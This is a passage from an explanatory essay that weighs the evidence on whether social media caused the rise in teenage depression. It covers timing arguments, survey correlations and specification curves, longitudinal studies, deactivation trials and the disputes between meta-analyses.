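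If he is right, the two causes interact, and we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed, because most of the increase will follow whichever cause came last. Suppose 8 per cent of teenagers are depressed to begin with. Losing independence alone would raise this to 9 per cent, getting phones alone would raise it to 10, and both together would raise it to 16. If independence declines first, the rate rises from 8 to 9 and then to 16 when phones arrive, so phones seem to account for 7 of the 8 extra percentage points. If phones had come first, they would have seemed to account for only 2.

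Felton also points out that smartphones and social media spread gradually, so it isn't obvious when their effects should have begun. One could argue for the year when the first teenagers joined social media, the year when half had a smartphone, or the year when those without one started missing parties. The year when half of Americans had a smartphone, 2012, became the usual choice after people had seen the depression graphs.

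The lag between exposure and harm is just as easy to adjust. Putnam's account puts decades between the arrival of television and the decline of clubs, while Twenge expects depression to follow phones almost at once. Both may be right about their own cases. But if researchers can choose any lag of up to fifteen years once they have seen the data, they can attribute a rise that began in 2012 to Instagram (2010), the iPhone (2007), Facebook (2004) or the home internet of the late 1990s. Twenge rules out the recession and lost independence by assuming that they would also act quickly, but she would need a separate reason to think so.

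### Making timing count for more

Timing would be better evidence if researchers stated the expected lag between exposure and harm before they looked at the results, and based it on how the harm is supposed to happen. Lost sleep should affect mood within days or weeks, while habits formed in puberty could take years to show an effect. Researchers who propose both mechanisms should state how much of the rise they attribute to each, because otherwise they can treat an early rise as confirming one and a late rise as confirming the other.

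Comparisons between countries help most when the technology arrived at different times. Haidt points out that girls' mental health worsened in many countries at roughly the same time, which counts against purely American causes. But he also says these girls all got smartphones at roughly the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of phones from that of anything else that reached rich countries in those years, such as new ways of talking about mental illness. If one country had adopted smartphones five years late and its teenagers had become depressed five years late, a shared cultural change would be a much poorer explanation. Staggered rollouts of television and fast internet within a country allow this kind of comparison.

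Researchers can also check outcomes that the suspected cause should not affect. If hospital visits by teenage girls for appendicitis had risen as fast as visits for self-harm, the likely explanation would be a change in how girls used hospitals or how hospitals kept records. Twenge's figures on middle-aged depression similarly count against causes that should have affected adults and teenagers alike. Researchers need to choose these outcomes before looking at the data, though, because anyone who searches through enough outcomes will find one that stayed level.

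Predictions are harder to adjust to fit the data than explanations offered afterwards. *Academic Pressure Cannot Explain the Mental Illness Epidemic* reports that psychologists criticised Twenge in 2017 for raising the alarm over what looked like two or three years of data. Depression kept rising up to and through the pandemic, so she was right that the change was not a brief fluctuation. This is weaker evidence for her explanation, because the rise could also have continued under most of the rival causes.

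Ferguson also argues that researchers decided social media harms girls more only after seeing girls' rates of mental health problems rise, and that they would have called boys the vulnerable ones if boys' rates had risen instead. In his Australian figures, young people's distress began to fall about three years before the country banned social media for under-16s, while phone use stayed high. Nobody who blamed phones for the rise had predicted this fall. Phones could still have caused the earlier rise, since a second influence may have later reduced distress, but anyone who argues this should be able to name that influence.

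Putnam predicted in 1995 that Americans would join, trust and vote even less in 2010, unless some favourable period effect intervened. Trust did fall further, but turnout in the 2008 presidential election was well above that of 1996. Because he had allowed for this exception, Putnam could call the higher turnout a period effect and keep his theory of generations intact. He could have made the forecast stricter by specifying how large a rise in turnout, and how long-lasting, would count against his theory.

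## Survey correlations and the dispute over effect size

Because the timing of a trend can't show whether social media harms the teenagers who use it, researchers have relied mostly on large surveys that ask teenagers about their screen time and mood. People on opposite sides of the dispute have analysed the same surveys, and most find that heavier users report somewhat worse mental health. They disagree about whether the difference is large enough to matter and what causes it.

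### Running every defensible analysis

A researcher with such a survey has many choices. She can measure wellbeing by one question about hopelessness or by the average of thirteen questions about mood and self-esteem. She can count television as technology or leave it out, and adjust for family background or not. Each choice changes the result, but readers usually see only the combination she settled on. Testing for statistical significance helps little, because with tens of thousands of respondents even a trivial correlation will be significant.

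In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski dealt with this by running thousands of the reasonable combinations, a method called specification curve analysis. Orben explains it in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. She listed every defensible way to measure wellbeing and technology use, with and without adjustment for other factors. She then ran a regression for each combination, ordered the results from most negative to most positive, and took the median. Each result is a standardised coefficient, β, the difference in wellbeing, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more technology use. Without adjustment, β is the same as the correlation coefficient.

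The data came from 355,358 teenagers in three surveys: the CDC's school survey; Monitoring the Future, another American school survey; and the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born at the start of the century. The British survey allowed so many combinations that Orben ran only some of them.

| Survey | Defensible analyses | Median β | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
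| CDC school survey | 372 | −0.035 | −0.035 | −0.034 |
| Monitoring the Future | 40,966 | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| Millennium Cohort Study | 603,979,752 (20,004 run) | −0.032 | −0.068 | −0.005 |

Technology use explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing in the median British analysis, and less in the American surveys. The often-repeated figure of "at most 0.4%" comes from this result but is the highest of three medians, so many individual analyses gave higher figures. For the British question about hours on social media, the median was 0.9 per cent.

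The link is unlikely to be due to chance. Orben created 500 artificial versions of each survey in which technology and wellbeing were unrelated, and none gave a median as large as the real one. She ran the same analyses for other parts of teenagers' lives to judge whether the link was big enough to worry about. In the CDC survey, bullying was linked to low wellbeing more than four times as strongly as technology use was, and binge drinking about three times as strongly. Eating potatoes was linked to low wellbeing nearly as strongly as technology use was. Orben concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change of policy.

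The widely reported comparison with eating potatoes is a weaker argument than it seems. Potatoes presumably don't make teenagers miserable, so the comparison shows that a correlation of this size can arise without any harm, but not that a real effect of this size would be harmless. The result also depends on counting television as technology. The association with wellbeing was −0.042 for potatoes and −0.049 for television and electronic devices together, but the median for devices alone was −0.071. Comparing associations as ratios can also produce absurd results when the figure for technology is close to zero. In the Monitoring the Future survey, the association with low wellbeing was 33 times as strong for listening to music as for technology use.

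### Girls, social media and depression

Haidt and Twenge think that Orben and Przybylski hid the harm by averaging across different measures. The British survey includes a questionnaire in which parents rate whether their child is restless, shares readily with other children and is generally obedient. As Haidt and Rausch point out, answers like these have little to do with depression.

In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues reanalysed the same three surveys. They examined social media separately from television and other screens, and girls separately from boys. They gave each wellbeing scale equal weight and dropped some of the controls. Among girls, the median β for social media ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, stronger than the links between mental health and binge drinking or hard drugs. For symptoms of depression and anxiety alone, the median was about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys.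 Squaring −0.20 gives 4 per cent of the variation, ten times Orben and Przybylski's figure.

The 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows the same pattern. Its overall measure combined depression, anxiety and loneliness with happiness, a sense of purpose and social wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch contrast the correlation of 0.01 for this combined measure with 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, an article by Alec McClean and Jacob Lebwohl on Haidt's site After Babel, instead gives 0.12 for depression and 0.13 for anxiety. In both versions, the separate correlations are far larger than the combined one.

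An average correlation near zero can hide links that matter. Suppose heavier social media users are more anxious, with a correlation of 0.15, but also feel closer to their friends, again with a correlation of 0.15. If a study averages the two as measures of wellbeing, they cancel out and the overall correlation is zero. Researchers testing the claim that social media makes girls depressed should therefore look specifically at depression in girls.

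But researchers can narrow a question in many ways. Two sexes, five kinds of technology and four outcomes make 40 combinations, and if none of them had a real link, about two would still pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. Anyone who chooses a combination after seeing the results can choose the worst-looking one, perhaps without realising it. Orben checked where a 2017 analysis of Monitoring the Future by Twenge and colleagues fell among all the possible analyses. Twenge and colleagues had combined questions from different scales in a new way, and their result for social media was more negative than 88 per cent of the alternatives. Their result for reading news online was close to the middle, however, so they had not chosen the worst case every time.

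The 2022 reanalysis had a better reason for its choices, since Haidt's theory is about girls, social media and depression. But Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues already knew the 2019 results, and the theory took shape after girls' depression had risen. Choosing the narrow question before analysing the data would be more convincing. In *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (2025), Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, including Orben and Przybylski, did this by registering their hypotheses in advance. Among 3,340 British people aged 11 to 19, those judged by clinical raters to have a mental health condition spent more time on social media than the others, as predicted. The result doesn't show whether the illness or the heavier use came first.

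Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, approved of plotting every analysis but not of summarising them by a median. Their method gives more weight to the controls that the data support and reports each outcome separately. The links between technology use and wellbeing differed by device, by sex and by whether teenagers or parents rated the teenager's wellbeing, and some were large enough to matter in practice. In Orben's British results, the median was −0.046 when teenagers rated themselves and almost exactly zero when parents did. Orben suspects that some of the correlation arises because the same person answers the questions about screens and about mood. Parents may also fail to notice that a daughter is depressed.

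Semken and Rossell also object that an analysis that ignores family background counts as much towards the median as one that adjusts for it, so the median is biased if background matters. This objection doesn't support Haidt, because in the British data the link almost disappeared once Orben added controls, so the bias would have made technology look worse than it is.

Whether those controls belong in the analysis depends on what causes what. Orben adjusted for how close teenagers felt to their parents, among other things. If hours on Instagram lead a girl to quarrel with her mother, and the quarrels make her depressed, adjusting for closeness removes part of Instagram's harm from the estimate. If the quarrels came first and led to both the scrolling and the depression, leaving closeness out exaggerates the harm. A survey that questions each girl only once can't show which came first.

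### How a correlation of 0.13 can mean a doubled risk

*Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Kelly, Zilanawala and colleagues, 2019) analysed 10,904 fourteen-year-olds from the British cohort that Orben had used. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. A difference this large can exist among the same teenagers as a correlation that accounts for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation.

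About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys in the cohort were heavy users, so in a group of 1,000 there would be about 175. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 are depressed, a number invented for the example. If depression had nothing to do with social media, about 21 of the heavy users would be depressed. To get Hancock's correlation of 0.13, the number has to be 37:

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
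|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 37 | 138 | 175 |
| Everyone else | 83 | 742 | 825 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The correlation in a table like this is

*r* = (37 × 742 − 138 × 83) / √(175 × 825 × 120 × 880) ≈ 0.13

Of the 175 heavy users, 37 (21 per cent) are depressed, compared with 83 (10 per cent) of the other 825 people. The risk ratio is 2.1.

The correlation is small because social media use poorly predicts which teenagers are depressed. Most heavy users are not depressed, and most of the depressed teenagers are not heavy users. Orben's percentage measures how much of the variation among teenagers is associated with technology use, while the risk ratio measures how much more common depression is among the heaviest users. Orben also averaged over more outcomes and technologies, which lowered her figure further. For simplicity, the example compares heavy users with everyone else.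 Kelly and her colleagues compared them with the lightest users, which usually gives a larger ratio.

Neither number measures how much depression social media causes. If the whole link in the table were causal, bringing heavy users down to the 10 per cent rate would prevent about 19 of the 120 cases, or a sixth of all depression in the group. That would be a serious public health problem, but far too small to explain a doubling of the national rate.

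Haidt and Rausch also estimate the risk from a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, in which the odds of depression rose by 13 per cent for each extra daily hour of social media. Five hours would multiply the odds by 1.13⁵, or 1.84. For a teenager with a 10 per cent risk, odds of 1 to 9 would become 1.84 to 9, which is a risk of 17 per cent. Haidt and Rausch conclude that average use is associated with a risk more than 50 per cent higher than little or no use. The calculation assumes that the fifth hour raises the odds by the same percentage as the first.

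They also compare heavy social media use with more alarming factors than eating potatoes. For girls in the British cohort, they calculate a risk ratio of 2.65 for heavy social media use, 2.56 for online harassment, 2.45 for sleeping less than seven hours and only 1.22 for poverty. These ratios are unadjusted, so a girl who is harassed online, sleeps too little and uses social media heavily contributes to three of them.

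### Comparing people and following them

Confounding can be hard to remove even when researchers follow teenagers over time. *The longitudinal impact of social media use on adolescent mental health* (Plackett, Sheringham and Dykxhoorn, 2022) used a British household survey of 3,228 young people. Those who spent seven or more hours a day on social media at age 12 or 13 scored 3.87 points higher on a 40-point scale of mental health problems two years later than those who spent none. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

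Kelly, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *What (if anything) is going on?*, returned to the Millennium Cohort to compare its members at 14 and 17. Those with high depressive symptoms at both ages had 71 per cent higher odds of heavy social media use at 17 than those with high symptoms at neither. Repeated heavy use was not associated with steadily higher odds of depression in the same way. This suggests that depression leads to heavy use, but the measure of repeated depression includes symptoms at 17, so it doesn't establish which came first. Teenagers whose use changed between 14 and 17 showed no matching change in mental health, and the results were similar for girls and boys. However, social media answers at 17 were missing for 43 per cent of the sample, and a comparison across three years would miss an effect that lasted only a few months.

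Following people over time is most useful when researchers compare each person with herself. Suppose Anna spends four hours a day on social media, Beth spends one, and Anna is more depressed. Anna may also have poorer parents or a family history of depression. If a researcher follows Anna for several years and finds that her symptoms are worse than usual whenever she used social media more than usual the year before, her genes can't explain the pattern, because they didn't change. But something else that changed could explain it. If Anna's friends dropped her in the spring, she might have started scrolling more right away and become depressed later.

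Older studies often used a statistical model that mixes differences between people with changes in each person. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) separated the two, using data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which recruited 11,876 American children aged 9 or 10 and questioned them every year. When a child's social media use rose above her own average, her depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher than usual a year later. The standardised association was 0.07 from the first follow-up year to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third. Higher symptoms did not predict more use later. Children who generally used social media more did not generally have more depressive symptoms.

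This is good evidence against the idea that depression explains the whole link, at least in children this young. Parents rated the symptoms and children reported their own use, so a gloomy child's answers can't have produced the result. It is much weaker evidence of large harm. The simple correlations between use and symptoms never exceeded 0.06. Nagata and colleagues call a link of 0.07 medium-sized by the standards for this kind of model, where a child's earlier symptoms already predict much of her later ones. Even in the last year, the children averaged only 1.2 hours a day on social media, so we can learn little about heavy use from these results. Early puberty or the pandemic, which began before the last interviews, could also have increased both use and symptoms.

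### The three studies Odgers cited

McClean and Lebwohl argue that none of the three studies supports Odgers's view that depression usually comes first.

Hancock's meta-analysis includes 24 studies that followed people over time. In these, social media use did not predict later distress, and distress did not predict later use. McClean and Lebwohl are right that this gives Odgers no evidence that depression comes first. It doesn't support Haidt's claim that social media harms teenagers either, although the results combine teenagers with adults and depression with loneliness.

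In the second study, *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,891 Finnish teenagers five times. Depressive symptoms predicted small increases in active social media use, but active use did not predict later symptoms. McClean and Lebwohl object that the researchers asked how often teenagers chatted, posted and followed friends, not how long they spent online. They compare this to studying the effects of sugar by asking people only about fruit. Their criticism is fair if the harm comes from hours of scrolling. But following friends' pictures and posting one's own are central to Haidt's account of how girls come to compare themselves with others, so the study is more relevant than the comparison suggests.

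In the third study, Heffer and colleagues surveyed 597 Canadian schoolchildren twice, a year apart. Among girls, depression predicted later social media use, but use did not predict later depression, as Odgers would expect. Among boys, use predicted later depression with a slightly larger coefficient, but the result just missed statistical significance. McClean and Lebwohl add that use in the first year correlated with depression in the second at about 0.25 for both sexes. The correlation proves little, because children who were already depressed in the first year could have produced it.

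Two of the three studies therefore give Odgers some support, but the largest does not. McClean and Lebwohl also overstate their case when they conclude that three other, better studies found that social media use predicts later depression and not the reverse. Of these, only Nagata and colleagues tested both directions. Riehm and colleagues found that American teenagers who used social media for more than three hours a day had a 60 per cent higher risk of later depression and anxiety symptoms than non-users, but didn't test whether symptoms led to more use. Grund and Luciana tested only whether children's earlier traits predicted later use. They found that depression and anxiety did not, but that impulsive children and those with behaviour problems later spent more time on social media. If those children are also more likely to become depressed for other reasons, impulsiveness is another possible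 confounder.

The newest studies have not settled the dispute. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that Cheng and colleagues (2025) found no sign that social media use predicted later depression or anxiety symptoms in girls or boys, and have asked for the data. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, a 2026 study, found that depressive symptoms grew among young adolescents who felt worse after comparing themselves with people who seemed better off, but that the amount they used social media did not predict the change. This fits Haidt's belief that comparison is harmful, but girls who react badly to comparisons can also make them at school, and measuring hours online would not identify these girls.

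## Experiments in which people give up social media

Randomised trials can rule out the confounding that affects studies following teenagers over time, because chance decides who gives up social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran the largest trial so far, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They also applied the usual survey methods to the same participants, comparing them first with each other and then with their own earlier answers. Both methods produced estimates that differed from the trial's result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

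### A typical trial

*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants, an average of about 170 per trial. The average participant was 23, and 70 per cent were women. Every trial recruited college students or other adults, so none tested the young teenagers whom Haidt worries about most.

Researchers usually ask half of the volunteers to quit social media or limit it to a few minutes a day, while the other half carry on as before. Most trials last one to three weeks, according to *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026. Everyone answers questions about mood at the start and the end.

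Some researchers rely on participants' own reports that they cut down, while others collect the screen-time reports that phones produce. The phone reports sometimes show that a trial did not change use as intended. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* describes a trial in which students had to cut their use by 50 per cent and the control group by 10 per cent. The phones recorded cuts of 58 and 50 per cent, so there was almost no difference between the groups. In another trial, students limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes each but spent so much longer on messaging apps that their total screen time rose.

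In a drug trial, a placebo can keep participants from knowing whether they are getting the treatment, but people who quit social media know they have quit. A participant who has read that social media causes depression may expect to feel better without it, and this expectation may improve her mood or only change how she reports it. Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025) found that young adults' depression symptoms fell by 24.8 per cent during a week off social media. The study had no randomly assigned control group, so some participants might have recovered anyway. A control group would have addressed that problem, but participants' expectations could still have affected the results.

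For his pooled analysis, Ferguson checked whether each trial had hidden its purpose among unrelated questions and whether it had asked participants to guess what it was testing. Demand effects probably don't explain all the results, because in trials shorter than a week people tended to feel worse without social media, which someone trying to please the researchers would not report.

### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

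Allcott and colleagues ran two trials at once, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, before the 2020 American presidential election. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta put invitations at the top of 10.6 million Facebook feeds and 2.6 million Instagram feeds. The researchers included only adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to deactivate their account for $25 a week. This left 19,857 people in the Facebook trial and 15,585 in the Instagram trial, in each case less than 1% of those invited.

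The researchers randomly chose 27 per cent of participants and paid them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone knew they were in a study about quitting, which should have reduced demand effects, although the larger payment might have cheered people up. Before and after the experiment, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks.

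Meta's records showed who had logged in. In the five weeks when only one group was being paid to stay away, 15 to 20 per cent of that group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90 per cent of the control group. Because some people went back, the plain difference between the groups understates the effect of quitting. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the difference by the drop in use that the payment had produced. For Facebook, the drop was 87 per cent, so a difference in mood of about 0.052 standard deviations becomes

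0.052 / 0.87 ≈ 0.060

Quitting Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political.

Allcott and colleagues calculate that the average improvement, across both platforms and all three questions, is as large as if 3.8 per cent of people had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, they note that psychological treatments improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, and that distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

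Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from quitting Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. This is roughly what Haidt would predict. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. On Facebook, people over 35 gained the most.

Participants also switched to other apps. Among the quarter or more whose phones the researchers tracked, people who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved, about 20 minutes a day, on other apps. Those who quit Facebook used it for 37 minutes less a day but reduced their total time on apps by only 9 minutes. If TikTok makes a young woman feel as bad as Instagram does, switching from one to the other won't help her, and the trial will show no effect even though both are harmful.

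### Distressed students, a secret study and blocked phones

Davis and Goldfield (2025), in *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out*, tested a limit on all social media among the 220 distressed young people mentioned earlier, who had more to gain. Half of them limited social media on their phones to an hour a day. Those who cut down were less depressed and anxious, slept better and worried less about missing out, and both men and women benefited. The trial is good evidence that cutting down can help troubled young people, although they may also have the strongest hopes that it will work. It can't show how much everyone else would benefit.

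In 2020, Meta also ran an experiment, called Project Mercury, that it didn't publish. The company and the research firm Nielsen asked randomly selected Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a week. According to Meta's summary, quoted by Haidt and Rausch, people who stopped using Facebook reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta then called off further work, dismissing the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative" about the company. The summary became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by American school districts.

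This demand-effect objection applies to every trial that relies on questionnaires. But Meta had an obvious interest in raising it, and the sensible response would have been to run a better trial. Project Mercury supports the claim that quitting Facebook helps, but Haidt and Rausch give no effect size, so their account doesn't show how much it helps.

Participants' hopes for an experiment are less likely to affect a performance test than a mood questionnaire. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), Noah Castelo and colleagues used an app to block the internet on people's phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on computers. They reported better moods and did better on a test of sustained attention.

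The finding that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes is weak evidence, because 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³) would do so by chance if each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The comparison with people whose phones still worked normally is more informative. But the app blocked news, games and everything else online, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from losing social media.

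### Why the pooled results differ

Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval includes zero, he concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting down would improve teenagers' mental health. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed his data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (2025) and found that the result depended on how long people had cut down. May, Malouff and Meynadier pooled only trials that measured depression in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025). In the table, positive numbers mean people felt better with less social media.

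| Analysis | Trials | All outcomes | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | 0.09 | – | – |
| Thrul and colleagues | 20 of Ferguson's | −0.18 under a week; 0.16 for a week or more | – | – |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| The same, without problematic trials | fewer | – | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| May and colleagues | 10 | – | 0.25 | – |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | – | 0.22 | 0.19 |

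Haidt and Rausch cite effect sizes of 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety, which exclude the problematic trials. Excluding those trials makes the effect on anxiety look much larger and the effect on depression slightly smaller.

Ferguson's average is low mainly because of the experiments he included. In seven of the 27, people were exposed to social media, typically for 10 to 30 minutes, instead of giving it up. In four others, people gave it up for less than a week. Without these 11 experiments, the average is close to Burnell and colleagues' 0.17.

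Haidt and Rausch attribute the bad results of short trials to withdrawal. This is plausible, but it means short trials can't count against their view, because they would treat an improvement in mood as evidence that social media is harmful and a worse mood as withdrawal. Longer trials are a better test, but their results are mixed. The 2026 preprint found larger effects on depression in longer trials, while Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Participants in the election study stayed away for longer than those in any comparable earlier trial, and the effects were among the smallest.

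When Rausch and Haidt first split Ferguson's experiments by length, they took simple averages, so a trial of 86 people counted as much as one of 1,661. Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, weighted the trials by precision. The average effect was 0.177 for trials of several weeks, 0.154 for one week and −0.172 for shorter ones, and all three intervals included zero. Rausch and Haidt later added weighted averages and intervals to their article. Thrul and colleagues found a significant benefit when they grouped all trials of a week or longer together, but like Rausch and Haidt, they chose their groups after Ferguson had published the data.

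David Stein attributes Ferguson's result to combining different outcomes. In Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, he calculates an average effect of 0.22 for nine trials that measured depression or anxiety and −0.03 for twelve that measured only things like loneliness or satisfaction with the day. Elsewhere in the article he gives these averages as 0.27 and −0.12. All the single-day trials were in the second group, so his comparison again partly reflects how long the trials lasted. In Burnell and colleagues' larger collection, the effects were nearly the same for positive feelings (0.17) and negative ones (0.18).

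Ferguson also made questionable decisions about individual trials. In one, 40 people spent half an hour on each of four activities: using social media, studying, walking on a treadmill and sitting in a quiet room doing nothing. Their mood fell while they used social media, but it fell further while they did nothing. Because Ferguson compared these two conditions, the trial became the strongest evidence in his collection that social media is good for people. One of the trial's authors sided with his critics. Ferguson kept his interpretation, though he agreed he had counted 80 participants instead of 40.

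The pooled figures can't include the election study, because the 31,282 people who finished it far outnumber all the participants in any of the later analyses. Adding it might change the averages less than one would expect. In the usual method, each trial has the weight

*w* = 1 / (*τ*² + *v*)

where *v* is the uncertainty due to the trial's limited size and *τ*² is the variance of the true effects between trials. Jané estimates *τ*² at 0.056 for Ferguson's collection. With that value, a trial of 170 people has a weight of about 12.5 and the Facebook trial about 17.6. The Facebook trial is about a hundred times larger but would count only 1.4 times as much.

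Giving small trials a lot of weight in an average is reasonable if the true effect varies, as it may between a distressed student who limits every platform and a 50-year-old who quits Facebook. It is a mistake if small trials with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished. Allcott and colleagues found effects ranging from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations in seven earlier trials, most of them much smaller than their own. The largest effect came from a trial of 140 people. May and colleagues still found an effect of 0.25 after adjusting for publication bias, but such adjustments are rough with only ten trials. The evidence suggests that a few weeks off social media helps young adults slightly on average, probably by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

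### From a small shift to a third of all depression

Haidt and Rausch argue that an effect this small matters a great deal when it applies to millions of people. On the Warwick–Edinburgh scale described earlier, they treat a score below 41 as a sign of probable clinical depression. With a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, that cut-off is

(51 − 41) / 7 = 1.43

standard deviations below the mean, and on a bell curve 7.7 per cent of people score lower. If two weeks of reduced use raises everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, the cut-off is then 1.65 standard deviations below the new mean. Only 5.0 per cent of people score below it. Depression has therefore fallen by about a third, and a return to normal use would raise it by about a half.

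The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the size of the shift:

| Average gain, in standard deviations | Where the figure comes from | Share below 41 | Fall in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Haidt and Rausch's figure for wellbeing | 5.0% | 35% |
| 0.17 | 32 trials, all outcomes | 5.5% | 28% |
| 0.11 | quitting Instagram, women aged 18–24 | 6.2% | 19% |
| 0.06 | quitting Facebook, all adults | 6.8% | 11% |
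| 0.04 | quitting Instagram, all adults | 7.1% | 7% |

The calculation also assumes that everyone gains equally. Only people near the cut-off affect the result. If they gained half the average, the share would fall to 6.2 per cent instead of 5.0, and if they gained twice the average, it would fall to 3.1. The election study found no significant difference in benefit between people who started out happier and those who started out unhappier, but an earlier trial led by some of the same researchers found that unhappier people benefited more from quitting Facebook.

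If everyone's score improves by about 1.5 points on a scale from 14 to 70, the people who stop counting as depressed are those who started between about 39.5 and 41. A doctor might not notice any change in them. Someone who started at 30 improves by the same amount but still counts as depressed. The 2026 preprint used a different method and estimated that a short reduction in social media use worldwide could prevent 17.5 per cent of cases of depressive symptoms. That is half of what Haidt and Rausch calculate, although the preprint's pooled effect on depression was also 0.22.

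The choice of effect size matters as much for the question of historical trends. Suppose that taking up social media harmed teenagers as much as quitting helps the people in these trials. In 2010, 8 per cent of American teenagers had a major depressive episode. A shift of 0.22 standard deviations would raise that rate to 11.8 per cent, a rise equal to about half of the increase recorded by 2019. A shift of 0.06 would raise it to 8.9 per cent, about an eighth of the recorded increase.

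Quitting social media may not undo the effects of joining. In an example from Felton, a girl called Alice learns from years on social media to compare herself with everyone she sees, and three weeks away does little to break the habit. A three-week trial would then underestimate the harm of having joined. It could also overestimate the lasting benefit of quitting, if Alice's mood improves only while the change is new. And because the trials change one person's habits at a time while that person's friends stay online, they don't measure the effect of a whole group quitting together.

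### New trials in 2026

Trials have begun to include people other than Western students, but most don't yet have results that could settle these questions. The UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) involved 13- to 17-year-olds, the age group missing from Burnell and colleagues' collection. The teenagers tried a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or deleting their social media apps. The study was small and relied on their own accounts, and the researchers did not design it to show cause and effect.

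*Deactivation Experiment*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes plans for a much larger trial in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries would reduce their social media use for two weeks. The plans follow pilots with 894 people in three countries. An earlier trial listed by the centre restricted participants' use of WhatsApp in Brazil before the 2022 election. Participants remembered fewer false rumours, but their wellbeing did not change significantly.

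*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applied the same approach to AI. The researchers paid people $80 to give up AI for two weeks and paid the control group $5.71, the same rate for one day. They recruited 625 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but probably too few to detect a benefit as small as that of quitting Facebook.

In *What's up without WhatsApp?*, Muchtar and Resosudarmo (2026) registered a trial that measures social capital directly. They planned to recruit about 1,200 household heads in three remote island communities in Indonesia and block WhatsApp on half of the eligible participants' phones for four hours a day over six days. Their social capital index averages three short questionnaires on close ties, looser ties and contact with old friends. The planned sample is large enough to detect a change of slightly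 less than 0.2 standard deviations. Fieldwork was due to finish in September 2026.

A fall in the index would show that WhatsApp helps these islanders stay in touch, which is the opposite of what Putnam feared from television. Six days is too short for anyone to leave a club or lose trust in strangers. Participants with and without the restriction also live in the same villages, so when one person's WhatsApp stops working, her neighbours in the control group may lose touch with her.

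## Why effects on one person and effects on a society can differ

Felton argues that the trials are a poor test of the social media hypothesis, partly because each participant quits while her friends stay online. Quitting alone could bring only a small benefit whether mass adoption does a lot of harm or hardly any. Felton defends the hypothesis only against the claim that small effects in the trials refute it.

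### Quitting for weeks and joining for years

In the trials, scattered individuals quit social media for weeks, whereas the hypothesis is about a generation joining it and using it for years.

For a 16-year-old who joined social media at 14, the hypothesis is about how her two years on it compare with the same two years spent off it. A typical trial compares two people who have both already used it for two years, one of whom then stops for three weeks while the other continues. This comparison misses any effect the two years had on both of them.

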